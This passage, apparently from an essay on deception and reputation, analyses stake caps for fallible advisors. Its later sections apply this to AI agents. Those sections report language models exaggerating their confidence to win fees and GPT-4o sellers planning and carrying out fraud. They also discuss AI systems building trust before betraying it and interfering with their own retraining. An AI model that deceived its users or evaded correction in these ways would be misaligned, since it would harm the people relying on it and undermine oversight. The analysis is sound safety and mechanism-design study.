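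Among listeners who had heard four true messages, 57% became steadily more trusting through the key fifth period, apart from small fluctuations. Only 24% became more trusting for four periods and then more cautious in the fifth, and 19% followed neither pattern. Over the first five periods, the expected score was 615 points for the trusting group, 695 for the cautious group and 675 for a listener who ignored every message. The trusting group would therefore have done better without an advisor.

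### Three quarters coarse, one quarter rational

Ettinger and Jehiel explain these results by supposing that a quarter of the players on each side are rational and the rest are coarse. Coarse deceivers don't see that a message sent now affects how much the listener will trust the next one, so they lie at random half the time. Rational deceivers always use the deceptive tactic. One in 32 coarse deceivers also uses it by chance, which brings the predicted share of deceivers who use it to about 27%.

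Rational listeners copy the coarse ones for four periods so that a rational deceiver cannot tell the two groups apart. The rational listeners then raise their distrust to 1/2. The deceiver accepts losing to one listener in four because it does so well against the other three. On average it should earn 371 points over the first five periods, compared with at most 236 if it lies earlier.

The match with the observed 28% proves little, because the economists chose the share of rational players to fit it. It is more impressive that the same share is close to the 24% of listeners who turned cautious, and that the model predicts an 80-point gap between the two groups of listeners, when the observed gap was 79 points. Deceivers' earnings from the tactic were also close to the prediction.

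The model predicts the average level of trust less accurately. With three quarters coarse and one quarter rational listeners, average distrust in the key period should be 0.20, well below the observed 0.29. Early liars also earned much more than predicted, because listeners who had exposed a deceiver often kept trying to guess the truth when they should have settled on 1/2.

In some additional sessions, listeners estimated the probability that their advisor was a machine. The trusting listeners treated a true message in period 4 as good evidence of honesty, and a true message in period 5 as no better evidence than one in period 4. The cautious listeners learned almost nothing from a true message in period 4 and a great deal from one in period 5. This is fairly direct evidence that the two groups understood the advisor's record differently, and it is hard to explain by carelessness with numbers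 alone.

Level-k reasoning, a rival explanation in which people think only a fixed number of steps ahead, also predicts the deceptive tactic. But it predicts that some listeners will expect the lie and choose a distrust of about 0.8 in the key period, and that some deceivers will respond by telling the truth there. Almost nobody did either. Players overlooking the heavier weight cannot explain the results either, because Bayesian deceivers who missed it would have used the tactic even less.

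### Where the coarse account fails

The next table compares how often deceivers used the tactic with both predictions.

| Sessions | Bayesian prediction | Three quarters coarse | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14% | 27% | 28% |
| 10% honest advisors | 7.5% | 27% | 25% |
| Key weight of 10 | 18% | 27% | 19% |
| Listeners know deceivers' aims | 14% | 27% | 19% |
| Game ends after key period | 14% | 27% | 5% |

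The Bayesian theory fits worst in the sessions with fewer honest advisors. Deceivers there used the tactic more than three times as often as predicted, so advisors who reached the key period with a clean record lied in it about two times in three. Listeners would have done better to lean toward the opposite of what the message said.

The result for a weight of 10 is more awkward than Ettinger and Jehiel suggest. They correctly emphasise that the tactic did not become more common, whereas the Bayesian theory predicts an increase. But the observed 19% is almost exactly the level that theory predicts, and well short of 27%. With only three sessions at this weight, the fall from 28% could partly be chance.

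Neither theory explains the sessions that ended after the key period. Deceivers there seem to have lied at random in every period, and only 5% used the tactic. Their freedom to choose the number of lies can't be the reason, because 28% of deceivers used the tactic in another set of sessions that gave them the same freedom over twenty periods. The economists suspect that people reason differently in a simpler game. The finding is a reason not to assume that deceivers always save their lies for the largest decision.

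### What listeners learned

Listeners as a group learned very little over the five standard rounds. The trusting pattern was as common in the last round as in the first two, at 56%. But in the last two rounds, 30% of listeners who had met the deceptive tactic turned cautious at the key period, compared with 3% of those who had never met it.

Listeners learned much more from encountering the tactic when they knew the deceivers' aims. Among listeners who knew these aims, 57% of those who had already encountered the tactic turned cautious, against 16% of those who had not. The information did little good in the first two rounds, when the tactic still earned deceivers far more than lying earlier did (375 and 386 points, against 298 and 257). From the third round on, the tactic had no significant advantage.

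A warning about the advisor's motives seems to work mainly on people who have already been deceived. In the laboratory, those people lose a few points. Someone who makes one very large decision in a lifetime, such as where to put a pension, may not be able to recover from the loss. A stake cap is more useful to that person than to a professional who sees hundreds of advisors.

### How far the results carry

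The subjects were students who earned an average of €15.45 for about an hour and a half. *Does the truth come naturally?* (2016), an experiment on honesty under time pressure, summarises earlier evidence on whether the size of the payment matters in such games. Behaviour changes when researchers introduce small stakes, then hardly varies over a wide middle range. It may change again when the stakes approach a month's salary, though other studies found no effect even there. The experiment in Paris is therefore weak evidence about sums that could ruin someone. This objection applies less to the comparison between weights of 5 and 10, because both theories depend on how large the key period is relative to the others, and that ratio doubled.

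A more serious limitation is that the experimenters told listeners how often deceivers lied on average but nothing about when, which is exactly the knowledge a coarse listener is supposed to have. Ettinger and Jehiel reply that people outside the laboratory also tend to know how common lying is in general but not its details. This seems plausible for used-car dealers, but less so for a single advisor whom the listener has known for years.

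In other ways, listeners could protect themselves more easily in the laboratory than in real life. They knew from the start which period was key, though most still failed to prepare for it. They also learned about every lie immediately. By contrast, *The Way People Lie in Markets* (Tergiman and Villeval, 2020) used a repeated investment game in which investors could discover some lies afterwards, while others remained deniable. Letting people build a reputation reduced the discoverable lies but had no effect on the deniable ones.

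Reputation can also restrain advisors who, unlike the deceivers in Paris, share some of the listener's interests. In *Fool Me Once*, Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020) studied leaders who often gained more than their followers from a joint investment. These leaders sometimes passed up chances to recommend a profitable investment to stay credible.

Neither experiment repeats the test in which a deceiver faces one known peak in the stakes. Jehiel describes the experimental validation of the wider theory as "still in its infancy".

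### What this means for a cap

Doubling the key weight doubled what deceivers could gain from the lie, but they did not use the tactic more often. One possible reason is that it also doubled the listener's loss. In a one-shot experiment published in 2005, Uri Gneezy found that people lied more when a lie earned them more, and less when it cost the other person more. The two effects may partly cancel when the stakes rise equally for both sides, although the Paris experiment can't separate them.

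Capping the stakes at 5 instead of 10 halves the damage a listener suffers from a given lie at a given level of trust, but there is no sign that it reduces the number of deceivers who wait for the key period. The Bayesian theory predicted both benefits, with the share of such deceivers falling from 18% to 14%.

If the true rate is the same at both weights, the cap halves the total damage from key-period lies. If the observed rates are taken at face value, the cap reduces it by only about a quarter. Multiplying each rate by its weight shows that the average deceiver exposed 1.9 units of stakes to such a lie at a weight of 10, and 1.4 at a weight of 5. No session used a key weight below 5, so the results don't show whether a tighter cap would remove the tactic.

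Ettinger and Jehiel also suggest that a heavier key period attracts more attention, since 30% of listeners turned cautious when its weight was 10, compared with 24% in the standard game. The difference is small and may be due to chance. If it is real, a cap makes the dangerous decision less conspicuous, so some listeners will examine the advice less carefully.

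## Lowering the stakes of the key period: what is saved and what is lost

The Paris experiment didn't test a cap that lowers the key period's stakes to the level of the other periods, but the Bayesian and coarse theories both make predictions for that case. The figures below for the twenty-period game are new calculations from the two theories.

Suppose the key period has a weight of 10, out of 29 units of stakes in the whole game. A cap of 1 lets the advisor influence only one of those 10 units. The listener decides the other 9 without advice and earns 3/4 on each. The gains and losses below compare the listener with someone who never takes advice, and the deceiver with a known liar, who gets 1/4 per unit. On this measure, the deceiver's gain equals the listener's loss.

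### A listener who understands the deceiver

Let δ(k) be the weight of period k and d(k) the listener's distrust of an advisor who has not yet lied. As in the three-decision example, a deceiver must be equally willing to lie now or a period later. With each side weighted by its own stakes, this gives

δ(k)(1 − 2d(k)) = δ(k+1)[(1 − d(k+1))² − 1/4].

As before, the product of the chances of a true message, 1 − d(k), must equal the share of honest advisors. Here the product runs over periods 1 to 5.

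With 20% honest advisors and a cap of 1, the solution for distrust is 0.43, 0.37, 0.29, 0.18 and 0.05. The cap lowers the deceiver's gain from 0.143 to 0.078, and it lowers the share of deceivers who tell the truth four times and then lie in the fifth period from 18% to about 1.4%.

The cap weakens the deceiver and almost eliminates the deceptive tactic, but it also lowers the listener's average gain from advice from 0.93 to 0.85. The loss comes from the first four periods. When a large decision lies ahead, deceivers tell the truth more often to protect their records, and the listener benefits from this. The cap raises the share of deceivers who lie in the first period from 47% to 53%, and the value of the first four messages drops from 0.16 to 0.06. The key period's value to the listener rises slightly, from 0.02 to 0.04, even though the cap removes nine tenths of its stakes. The remaining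 0.75 comes from the fifteen later periods, when only honest advisors still have clean records, and the cap doesn't affect it.

The minimax argument already implied that a cap could not help a Bayesian listener. The calculation also shows that the cap does little harm when most advisors are deceivers, because the listener would hardly rely on the key message even without it.

### A listener who doesn't

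A coarse listener's distrust falls to 0.10 by the fifth period whatever the stakes. Telling this listener four truths costs a deceiver 0.64. The lie in the key period then earns 0.9² − 1/4, or 0.56, per unit of stakes. If W is the weight of the key period, the deceptive tactic therefore earns

0.56W − 0.64.

This is 4.96 when W is 10 and slightly negative when W is 1. Under the cap, the deceiver does better by lying at once, which earns 0.11.

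The cap therefore reduces the deceiver's gain by 4.85. Since four advisors in five are deceivers, the listener saves about 3.9 on average. But the listener now decides nine units alone, and an honest advisor would have added 0.24 on each. Since one advisor in five is honest, the listener loses about 0.4 on average from this. Overall, the cap turns the listener's loss of 2.61 from taking advice into a gain of 0.84, almost as much as the Bayesian listener gets.

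A cap of 1 is slightly tighter than necessary, because deceivers do better by waiting than by lying at once only if W is above about 1.34. Above that level, the listener loses 0.40 on average for each extra unit of stakes, because every deceiver waits for the key period. Below it, the listener gains about 0.05 per unit, because deceivers have already exposed themselves and only honest advisors are left. The best cap for this listener is therefore the highest one at which deceivers still don't wait. If the listener refuses all advice in the key period, the gain is 0.79.

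### When most advisors are honest

The conclusion changes if nine in ten advisors are honest. Without a cap, every deceiver then waits until the key period to lie, even against a Bayesian listener, while with the cap they all lie in the first period. The table shows the listener's average gain from advice in all four cases and how much of the change comes from each kind of advisor.

| Listener | Honest advisors | Gain without cap | Gain with cap of 1 | Saved on deceivers | Lost on honest advisors |
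|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 20% | −2.61 | 0.84 | 3.88 | 0.43 |
| Bayesian | 20% | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Coarse | 90% | 5.88 | 4.43 | 0.58 | 2.02 |
| Bayesian | 90% | 5.98 | 4.44 | 0.40 | 1.94 |

The cap helps the listener only in the first row, where the listener trusts too much and deceivers are common. In the second row, the listener is already suspicious enough to avoid most of the losses the cap would prevent. In the last two rows, the cap still greatly reduces what each deceiver gains, but there are few deceivers, and nine in ten listeners give up good advice on nine units of stakes. The two kinds of listener do about equally well in those rows, because trusting nearly everyone does little harm when most advisors are honest.

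The saving of 3.88 in the first row assumes that every deceiver spots the coarse listener's weakness and exploits it fully. The students in Paris exploited listeners less and were less gullible themselves. If 19% of deceivers had used the tactic, as at a key weight of 10, and average distrust had been 0.29, as in the standard sessions, listeners would have lost only about 0.05 on average from advice on the nine units. If 28% of deceivers had used it, the loss would have been 0.21. The cap would still have left listeners better off, but only slightly.

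### Where the balance tips

For a coarse listener, the cap of 1 neither helps nor hurts when about 72% of advisors are honest. Below about 46%, a coarse listener without a cap would do better to ignore all advice. Between these two figures, the advice is worth having even without the cap, but the cap improves the result.

The 72% is close to the three in four that a listener needs to believe a message completely when every deceiver lies. The exact figure for a cap of 1 is slightly lower because a cap that tight also discards some stakes too small for a deceiver to wait for.

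In general, the break-even share of honest advisors equals what the listener can earn per unit by deciding alone. An experienced investor who would get 0.9 alone needs 90% of advisors to be honest before trusting one fully on a large decision. Someone who could only toss a coin on a yes-or-no question needs just over half. A cap is therefore least harmful to people who decide well without advice.

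In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) find a similar switch between full trust and none. They consider a hospital that asks an AI which patients need a treatment, without knowing whether the AI is aligned with its aims or opposed to them. The hospital gains 1 for treating a patient who needs it, loses 1 for treating one who doesn't, and gets 0 for leaving a patient untreated. It can't check the AI's claims about particular groups of patients, but it knows how many patients need treatment overall, and the AI's report must match that total.

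The hospital can limit the harm by choosing what information to give the AI. If 25% of patients need treatment and the AI receives only an attribute that separates 1% of patients from the rest, it can cause wrong treatment for at most that 1%. This caps the stakes by share of patients instead of by sum of money. Raising the limit improves the best case by exactly as much as it worsens the worst case, so a partial limit is never better than both full scope and no scope. The hospital should give the AI full scope if the AI is more likely than not to be aligned, and no scope otherwise.

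The exception is a group in which between a third and two thirds of patients need treatment, because an opposed AI then has more ways to lie without contradicting the known total. In Fudenberg and Liang's example, 40% of patients need treatment. Full scope gains 0.4 at best and loses 0.6 at worst, while a cap of just under 20% of patients gains or loses about 0.2. The cap is the best choice when the chance that the AI is opposed is between one third and one half. A partial cap is worthwhile here because the possible harm grows faster than the possible benefit as the scope widens. In the advice game, a partial cap can be worthwhile for the coarse listener because it changes when the deceiver lies.

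A listener might try to avoid the loss from a cap by learning how deceivers behave. In the 20% case this would work well. A listener who could recognise the honest advisors would gain 1.45, and a coarse listener without a cap gets 4.06 less than that. Becoming Bayesian would close 87% of the gap.

Understanding helps much less in Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti's *The Confidence Game* (2026). An AI agent reports how confident it is about a task, and a user then either pays the agent to do the task or does it herself. The agent earns its fee whether or not it succeeds. When a language model played the agent, it claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail.

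Arghal and colleagues calculate that such reporting eliminates 68% of the gains from delegation. 71% of that loss comes from information missing from the reports, which the user can't recover however well she understands the agent. One likely reason for the difference is that their game has only two periods, and the user learns whether the agent would have succeeded only if she hires it. In the twenty-period game, the listener can check every message afterward without having to act on it.

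Their break-even condition also concerns ability rather than honesty. A user who faces only strategic agents should not delegate unless more than 64% of them are able. So a listener who correctly estimates the share of honest advisors may still set the cap too high if some of the honest ones lack ability.

### Losses that carry over

The investor who staked everything on each of ten tips was likely to end with nothing. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) calculates how much to stake instead, using the example of a gambler who receives tips over an unreliable wire and can bet on them at even money.

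The gambler's money grows fastest in the long run if he stakes a fraction of it equal to the chance that the tip is right minus the chance that it is wrong. If one tip in ten is false, that fraction is 80%. After ten tips of which nine were right, he would have about 40 times his starting money, whereas a gambler who bet everything every time would have nothing.

If the gambler's wife instead lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, Kelly says he should maximise his average winnings, and so bet the whole dollar. The twenty-period game is like the weekly dollar, because a loss in the fifth period, however large, doesn't change the stakes of the sixth. A pension fund is more like the money of a gambler who reinvests, because a loss leaves less to invest in later periods.

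The 80% rule is a kind of cap, but it does not protect a listener who misjudges how often tips are false. In the 20% case, a coarse listener would stake 80% of their wealth on the key message and would probably lose that money if every deceiver had waited.

A listener who dislikes losses may also prefer the cap when most advisors are honest, even though it lowers the average payoff. With 90% honest advisors and no cap, a coarse listener gains about 7.2 from an honest advisor and loses about 6.4 to a deceiver. With the cap, the gain is 5.0 and the loss is 0.65. The listener should prefer the cap if they mind losing one unit more than 3.5 times as much as they enjoy gaining one.

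### Losses that end the game

The case for a cap is stronger when one believed lie can ruin the listener. Suppose that a lie about the uncapped key decision also makes a coarse listener lose the fifteen later periods, perhaps because a firm has gone bankrupt, but that a lie about a decision with stakes of 1 does no such damage. The fifteen periods are worth 11.25 even without advice.

Without ruin, the cap saves about 5.8 for each deceiver the listener meets and costs about 2.25 for each honest advisor. If ruin adds a further loss of X, the cap breaks even when the share of honest advisors is

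(5.8 + X) / (8.05 + X).

With X = 0, this threshold is the earlier 72%. Losing the later periods raises it to about 88%, so if 90% of advisors are honest, the listener still does slightly better without the cap. If ruin means a loss of 100, the cap is worth having unless at least about 98% of advisors are honest. Even a very large loss doesn't justify capping every advisor, but the listener needs much better evidence of honesty before removing a cap.

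This formula treats ruin as a finite loss. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) takes a different approach to irreparable mistakes. It defines the payoff in each period as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that period, and it multiplies these chances instead of adding them. Suppose one plan is safe today but certain to end in disaster tomorrow, while another has a 50% chance of disaster on each day. Each plan's daily survival chances add up to 1, but multiplying them gives the chance of surviving both days, which is zero for the first plan and 25% for the second.

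The multiplication also changes what counts as good learning. An ordinary learning method succeeds if its average mistake per period shrinks towards zero, even if the total keeps growing. Plaut and colleagues let the learner ask a mentor for help, and require the learner's total extra chance of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, to shrink towards zero as the number of periods grows. They prove that, in general, a learner who asks the mentor in an ever smaller share of periods is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would always avoid one. The learner can avoid this if how the mentor decides is simple enough to learn and what is safe in one situation is usually safe in similar ones.

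This is an argument for referring the large decision to somebody else, instead of deciding it alone, after capping the stakes of an unreliable advisor's advice. But the mentor in the model always shows what it would really do, so the result doesn't help a listener whose only available mentor may be the deceiver.

Some irreversible losses are partial, such as a forest that shrinks a little with each bad decision. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) notes that the usual sum can still measure the "total amount of irreversible damage" in such cases. A limit on total losses, like the one needed for fallible advisors, suits this case.

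### Splitting the decision instead

The loss from the cap in the table comes mostly from the nine units that the listener decides alone. If the listener can split the key decision into ten separate pieces, the game has 29 equal periods. Deceivers then lie just as early as under the cap, but honest advisors can help with all the stakes.

With 20% honest advisors, splitting the large decision gives a coarse listener an average gain of 1.29 and a Bayesian one 1.30, close to the 1.45 that is the most any listener could gain by recognising the honest advisors. With 90%, both gain 6.46, and the most possible is 6.53. Splitting beats both the cap and no cap in all four cases. The minimax argument doesn't rule out this improvement for the Bayesian listener, because splitting changes the game by letting the listener check the advisor partway through the large decision.

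### Lies that come out late

Both the cap and the split rely on the listener discovering each lie before the next decision. If the truth about each message comes out four periods later than in the original game, a deceiver can lie five times before the listener discovers the first lie.

With 20% honest advisors, a coarse listener and a cap of 1, the deceiver's best plan is now to tell the truth for eight periods and then lie in the next five. This earns the deceiver 2.35, compared with 0.11 when the listener discovers lies at once. Although the stakes never vary, the deceiver again benefits from waiting, because five small decisions with unknown outcomes add up to one large one. The listener loses 1.08 instead of gaining 0.84.

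Without the cap, the listener would lose only 0.84, so the cap now does slightly more harm than good. This is partly because the key period arrives before the listener has confirmed any messages, when the listener still distrusts the advisor at 0.40. If the key period came after the listener had confirmed several true messages, the uncapped loss would be much larger.

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, study late information in a more general setting. They measure a learner's regret, which is how far its total reward falls short of what the best fixed strategy would have earned. Delay adds a fixed amount to the regret if outcomes arise by chance from a stable source, but multiplies the regret if an adversary may choose the outcomes.

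Their method for the adversarial case runs several copies of an ordinary learning algorithm. Each copy makes a decision, waits until its outcome arrives, and only then makes another. With a constant delay of τ periods, this takes τ + 1 copies, each of which handles its share of the n decisions. If the ordinary algorithm's regret over n decisions is at most f(n), the total is at most

(τ + 1) · f(n/(τ + 1)).

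For many algorithms, f grows roughly with the square root of n, so a delay of four periods multiplies the limit by about 2.2. If each copy makes one harmful mistake however long it runs, as a listener does who believes an advisor until a lie is exposed, the delay multiplies the limit by the full 5.

A listener who has to wait for outcomes should therefore apply the cap to the combined stakes of all decisions whose results are still unknown. In the example, a combined limit of 1 would allow advice on one full decision every five periods, or on a fifth of the stakes in every period. Either way, the listener gives up four fifths of the advice on ordinary decisions and most of the advice on the large one.

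## 2021 to 2026: stake caps for AI advisors and agents

In 2021, Christiano applied the assumption of capped stakes from his reputation protocol to AI systems that learn from delayed feedback. He calls a situation "low-stakes" if any small number of an AI system's decisions matters little. If the system starts to behave badly in such a situation, its developers can keep collecting examples and retraining it, and its behaviour will change before anything irreversible happens.

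Christiano proposed the case where each decision has low stakes as an easier problem for researchers to solve first. He didn't suggest that real decisions are all like this, but a stake cap is one way to bring them closer to it.

### How much a low-stakes system can lose

Christiano's target depends on three quantities:

- ρ is the most that any single decision can gain or lose.
- k is the number of decisions the system makes before its developers can retrain it on the results.
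- T is the total number of decisions.

The aim is for the system to lose no more than O(ρk√T) in total, compared with a system that always did what people wanted.

Suppose the system makes a million decisions worth 1 each on average, and k is 10. Ignoring the constant hidden in the O, the limit is 10,000 when ρ is 1, or 1% of the total value. If a single decision can lose 100, ρ is 100 and the limit is 1,000,000, which is the total value, so it guarantees nothing. With ρ still at 100, the limit falls to 1% of the total value only after ten billion decisions.

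Faster feedback helps as much as a tighter cap. Developers who retrain after every decision instead of every ten can allow stakes ten times as high for the same limit.

Christiano counts everything that follows from a decision as part of its stakes, assuming that the system behaves well afterwards. An email that gives away a password can therefore have far higher stakes than a $50 purchase, even if the two do equally little harm on the day. A spending limit would not prevent the email.

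The argument also makes two strong assumptions, that developers can score each decision correctly and that the system cannot interfere with its own training. Christiano admits that correct scoring is often impossible, because a decision's value may depend on facts that nobody learns for years. If the system could quickly take over the computers that retrain it, the decision to do so would matter enormously, and the situation would no longer be low-stakes.

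The standard proof of the √T limit covers only convex learning problems, in which small improvements always lead towards the best solution. Neural networks don't have this property, but Christiano expects them to behave much the same way. He would change his mind if experiments showed otherwise.

### Harm in thousands of small steps

Christiano himself raises the main objection to relying on low stakes. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. AI could still do great harm there if people couldn't understand the combined effect of the pieces.

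In the example with a million decisions, suppose each one wastes 5% of its value without anyone noticing. The total loss is 50,000, five times the limit for ρ = 1, although no decision loses more than 0.05. The limit fails because the developers score these decisions as good, so retraining never corrects them.

Halving the stakes of each decision halves the benefit as well as the waste, so a tighter cap doesn't solve this problem. A running total of losses doesn't help either, because nobody records the losses. People can limit only what they can measure, such as the total money or access the AI system has.

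In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a similar process in which AI agents gradually replace human judgment. Each handover can look reasonable and stay well controlled while people lose the power to direct their own lives. Businesses have little reason to stop this, because agents are faster than people and the harm doesn't show up as a financial loss.

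### Many copies of one model

A company can run thousands of copies of a model at once. If the model is a deceiver, so is every copy. The copies can lie at the same moment without communicating if they face similar decisions and choose the same way.

Suppose 1,000 advisors each advise on one decision with stakes of 1. Each advisor has a 90% chance of being honest, every deceiver lies, and the listener believes them all. On average, the listener gains 150 compared with having no advice. If the advisors are independent, about 100 of them lie, and the gain is almost certain to be between 120 and 180. If they are copies of one model, they are either all honest or all lying, so the listener has a 90% chance of gaining 250 and a 10% chance of losing 750. The listener then effectively faces a single decision with stakes of 1,000, even though each decision is within a cap of 1.

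Delayed results increase the danger. If each copy makes ten decisions before the first outcome arrives, 10,000 units of stakes are at risk. In Christiano's formula, k then has to count the decisions of all the copies, so it is 10,000 instead of 10. For a million decisions with ρ = 1, the limit on the total loss becomes 10 million, which is ten times the most that could be lost.

The cap must therefore cover everything that the copies decide within the feedback delay. To keep no more than 100 at risk, the listener could let the copies make 100 decisions at full size and wait for the results before allowing any more. This delays the advice but doesn't waste it, and a single exposed lie discredits every copy. The method doesn't work if the model can recognise the first batch and tell the truth until the restrictions end.

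Listeners may not know which of their advisors are copies. Reid and colleagues warn that agents built on one model share blind spots, and that no organisation on the open internet can check how many of the agents it meets run on the same model. They also describe how independent programs can disrupt a market by reacting to the same signals. Trading algorithms, which were not language models, contributed to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, which temporarily erased about $1 trillion in US share value.

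### Caps that loosen with a good record

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a system of "graduated authority" for AI agents that work for people or for other agents. An agent with a poor reputation would face "transaction value caps" and mandatory oversight, while one with a high reputation would work with little intervention. If an agent's reputation suddenly fell, the system would immediately cancel that agent's permissions.

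They recognise that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Among other remedies, they suggest replacing the single reputation score with signed credentials for particular skills, such as translating legal documents. An agent then couldn't use a record in translation to get work in finance. But it could still translate a thousand routine letters correctly and then mistranslate an important contract.

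In the advice game, the listener gains 1/4 per unit of stakes by believing a truth and loses 3/4 per unit by believing a lie. The listener can safely raise the cap after each true message by a third of that decision's stakes, because the loss from a lie at the new cap is then no more than the gains from the earlier truths plus 3/4 of the starting cap. For example, true advice on decisions with stakes totaling 300 raises the cap by 100. If the cap instead starts at 1 and doubles with every true message, a deceiver who always advises on decisions as large as the cap gives the listener about 256 over ten truths, then causes a loss of 768 with one lie.

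Tomašev and colleagues also want clients to divide tasks into parts small enough to check, which resembles splitting a large decision. When one agent hires another, it would pass on only the permissions needed for that part of the work. An agent's cap also needs to be shared among the agents it hires. If an agent with a cap of 100 hires ten others with caps of 100 each, the client has 1,000 at risk.

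The payment system in *AgentValve* (2026) directly limits the total that honest users can lose at any time. It is designed for markets that any AI agent can join, where payments that grow with a seller's reputation could let an attacker cause unlimited losses. Like *Bazaar*, it uses a network of trust. Total losses at any time cannot exceed the capacity of the links between honest and dishonest participants. The system reserves capacity for each payment so that simultaneous payments cannot use the same capacity.

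Faking a reputation can be very cheap. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) estimates that lifting an agent's score above a trust threshold on one network cost a median of $0.0027, while the median agent had received $0.70 in payments.

Reid and colleagues recommend hard limits on how fast an agent can act and how much it can use in total, though they admit that choosing the limits is difficult. They also recommend that a person approve any irreversible or high-value transaction. A limit on the total is still needed, because an agent can make many transactions just below the value that requires approval.

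According to Reid and colleagues, Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026, allowing some cardholders at two banks to authorise an AI agent to make purchases. The merchant and the banks can tell that an agent made the payment. Visa and Stripe launched comparable systems over the same period. Reid and colleagues describe how these systems identify agents but don't say how much they let agents spend. A bank that can identify an agent's payments can add them up, as it must to enforce a combined cap.

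### Betrayal at the largest decision or at the last one

Reid and colleagues warn that an agent may build trust and then defect when the stakes are highest. They call this deceptive tactic "last-mile betrayal". Their source is a 1982 paper by David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson on the repeated prisoners' dilemma.

In that paper, however, the stakes are the same in every round. A selfish player cooperates for most of the game because the other player might be someone who always returns cooperation. Cooperation breaks down near the end, when too few rounds remain to make it worthwhile. The model therefore explains why betrayal comes late, but it doesn't show that players wait for the largest decision.

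A cap can remove a peak in the stakes, but not the last decision in a series. Requiring approval for high-value transactions would also miss a final lie about an ordinary purchase.

### An agent that reports its own confidence

The last decision is also the weak point in Arghal and colleagues' Confidence Game. In this game, an AI agent reports high or low confidence before a user decides whether to hire it. The agent may have high or low ability, and it knows whether each task is easy or hard for it. An honest agent reports this truthfully, while a strategic one reports whatever earns it the most fees.

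Suppose success is worth 10 to the user. Doing the task herself always works but costs her 6, and the agent's fee is 2. She earns 4 on her own, so she should hire the agent only if its chance of success is above 60%. The agent succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones.

In the last period, a strategic agent has no future work to protect, so it always reports high confidence if the user hires only after a high report. If half of tasks are easy, a high report justifies hiring only when at least a quarter of agents are honest. If only 30% are easy, about 68% of agents must be honest. If 60% are easy, the user can hire after a high report even when no agent is honest.

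Arghal and colleagues divide the user's possible beliefs about the agent into regions:

- **Distrust.** The user never hires the agent, so its report makes no difference.
- **Conditional trust.** The user can hire after a high report, even though every strategic agent sends one.
- **Blind trust.** Within the region of conditional trust, the agent's reputation for ability can be so good, and its reputation for honesty doubtful enough, that the user may hire it whatever it reports.

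Fully honest reporting also cannot be sustained in the first of the two periods. If the user believed that every agent was honest, she would blame any failure on bad luck. A strategic agent could then claim high confidence on a hard task, fail, and keep its reputation.

#### What this means for a cap

Arghal and colleagues don't discuss caps, but their model implies that a cap which shrinks every task equally reduces what the user can lose without making the agent more honest. Dividing the value of success, her cost and the fee by ten still leaves her needing a 60% chance of success.

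The size of the present fee relative to the next one matters. Suppose the agent's reputation would survive a success but not a failure, and hard tasks succeed 20% of the time. The agent then exaggerates on every hard task if the present fee is more than 80% of the next. So it always exaggerates on them when the fees are equal, but only some of the time when the next fee is twice as large. A flat cap that makes the two tasks equal would remove this restraint, as it did in the models where stakes start small and grow.

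Raising the next fee even further doesn't change how often the agent exaggerates. It only makes the user more willing to forgive a failure. An agent whose reputation is good enough to survive a failure exaggerates on every hard task, whatever the fees. This is a problem for graduated authority, which places the fewest restrictions on the agents with the best reputations.

Refusing to use the agent on large tasks has another drawback here. The user learns about its performance only by hiring it, so she could use it for small tasks for years and learn nothing about how it handles large ones. Giving it a small part of a large task would provide at least some evidence.

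#### How a language model played

Arghal and colleagues tested a language model as the agent in 100 situations, pairing 25 combinations of beliefs about its honesty and ability with four weights on the present fee relative to the next. The model reported high confidence on 98% of easy tasks and more than half of hard ones. In situations where the theory predicted that it would exaggerate on every hard task, it exaggerated on about 72% of hard tasks.

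The model's rate of exaggeration hardly changed while the present fee had a low weight, but it rose by 12 to 16 percentage points once the weight passed the theoretical threshold. This rise occurred even where the model's reputation was safe and the weight should have made no difference. The model seems to have underestimated both how likely the user was to hire it and how secure its reputation was.

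In another test, the model answered real mathematics questions and estimated its chance of being right. Outside the game, it was right on 86.8% of the answers to which it gave at least 90% confidence. When its estimates affected whether it got the work, it was right on 74.0% of such answers. A user who allowed larger stakes whenever the agent claimed to be 90% sure would therefore underestimate the risk, by an amount that depends on what the agent stood to gain from the claim.

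### Language models as sellers, partners and advisors

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of cheating strategies in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*. They ran a market with ten sellers and ten buyers, all played by GPT-4o, for ten rounds and repeated it five times. A seller could make a $4 profit by honestly selling a good product or $6 by passing off a poor one as good. Buyers learned the quality after paying and then rated the seller.

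Before the sellers acted, the researchers asked them about their plans. The table shows how often the answers revealed an intention to exploit each weakness in the rating system.

| Planned strategy | Share |
|---|---|
| Cheat when the market is about to end | 100% |
| Leave and return under a new identity | 63% |
| Cheat early, before sellers have a record | 43% |
| Build a record on low stakes, then cheat on higher ones | 23% |
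| Cheat while recent bad ratings are still hidden | 16% |

The end of the market tempted sellers to cheat much more than higher stakes did, which fits the 1982 model better than the warning about last-mile betrayal. But these are stated intentions, and the questions may have suggested some of them. In practice, only about 13% of sales were fraudulent. Buyers also bought everything, so a bad rating cost a seller nothing, and a seller who cared only about profit would have cheated from the first round.

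Lei and colleagues then let sellers back their claims with a deposit, which was $8 for a product advertised as good. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge a false claim, and the seller would lose the deposit. This made cheating less profitable than honesty if buyers challenged more than a quarter of false claims. Fraud fell to about 3% of sales, and both sides earned more. Quality also did not fall, even in the last round, because a seller caught lying lost money immediately, whether or not there was future business to lose.

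Like restrictions on insider trading, a deposit of this kind reduces the reward for lying without capping what the buyer does. Someone must hold the money and establish the truth. Deposits also worked less well when the researchers told sellers that they faced a price war; fraud was then about as common with deposits as without them.

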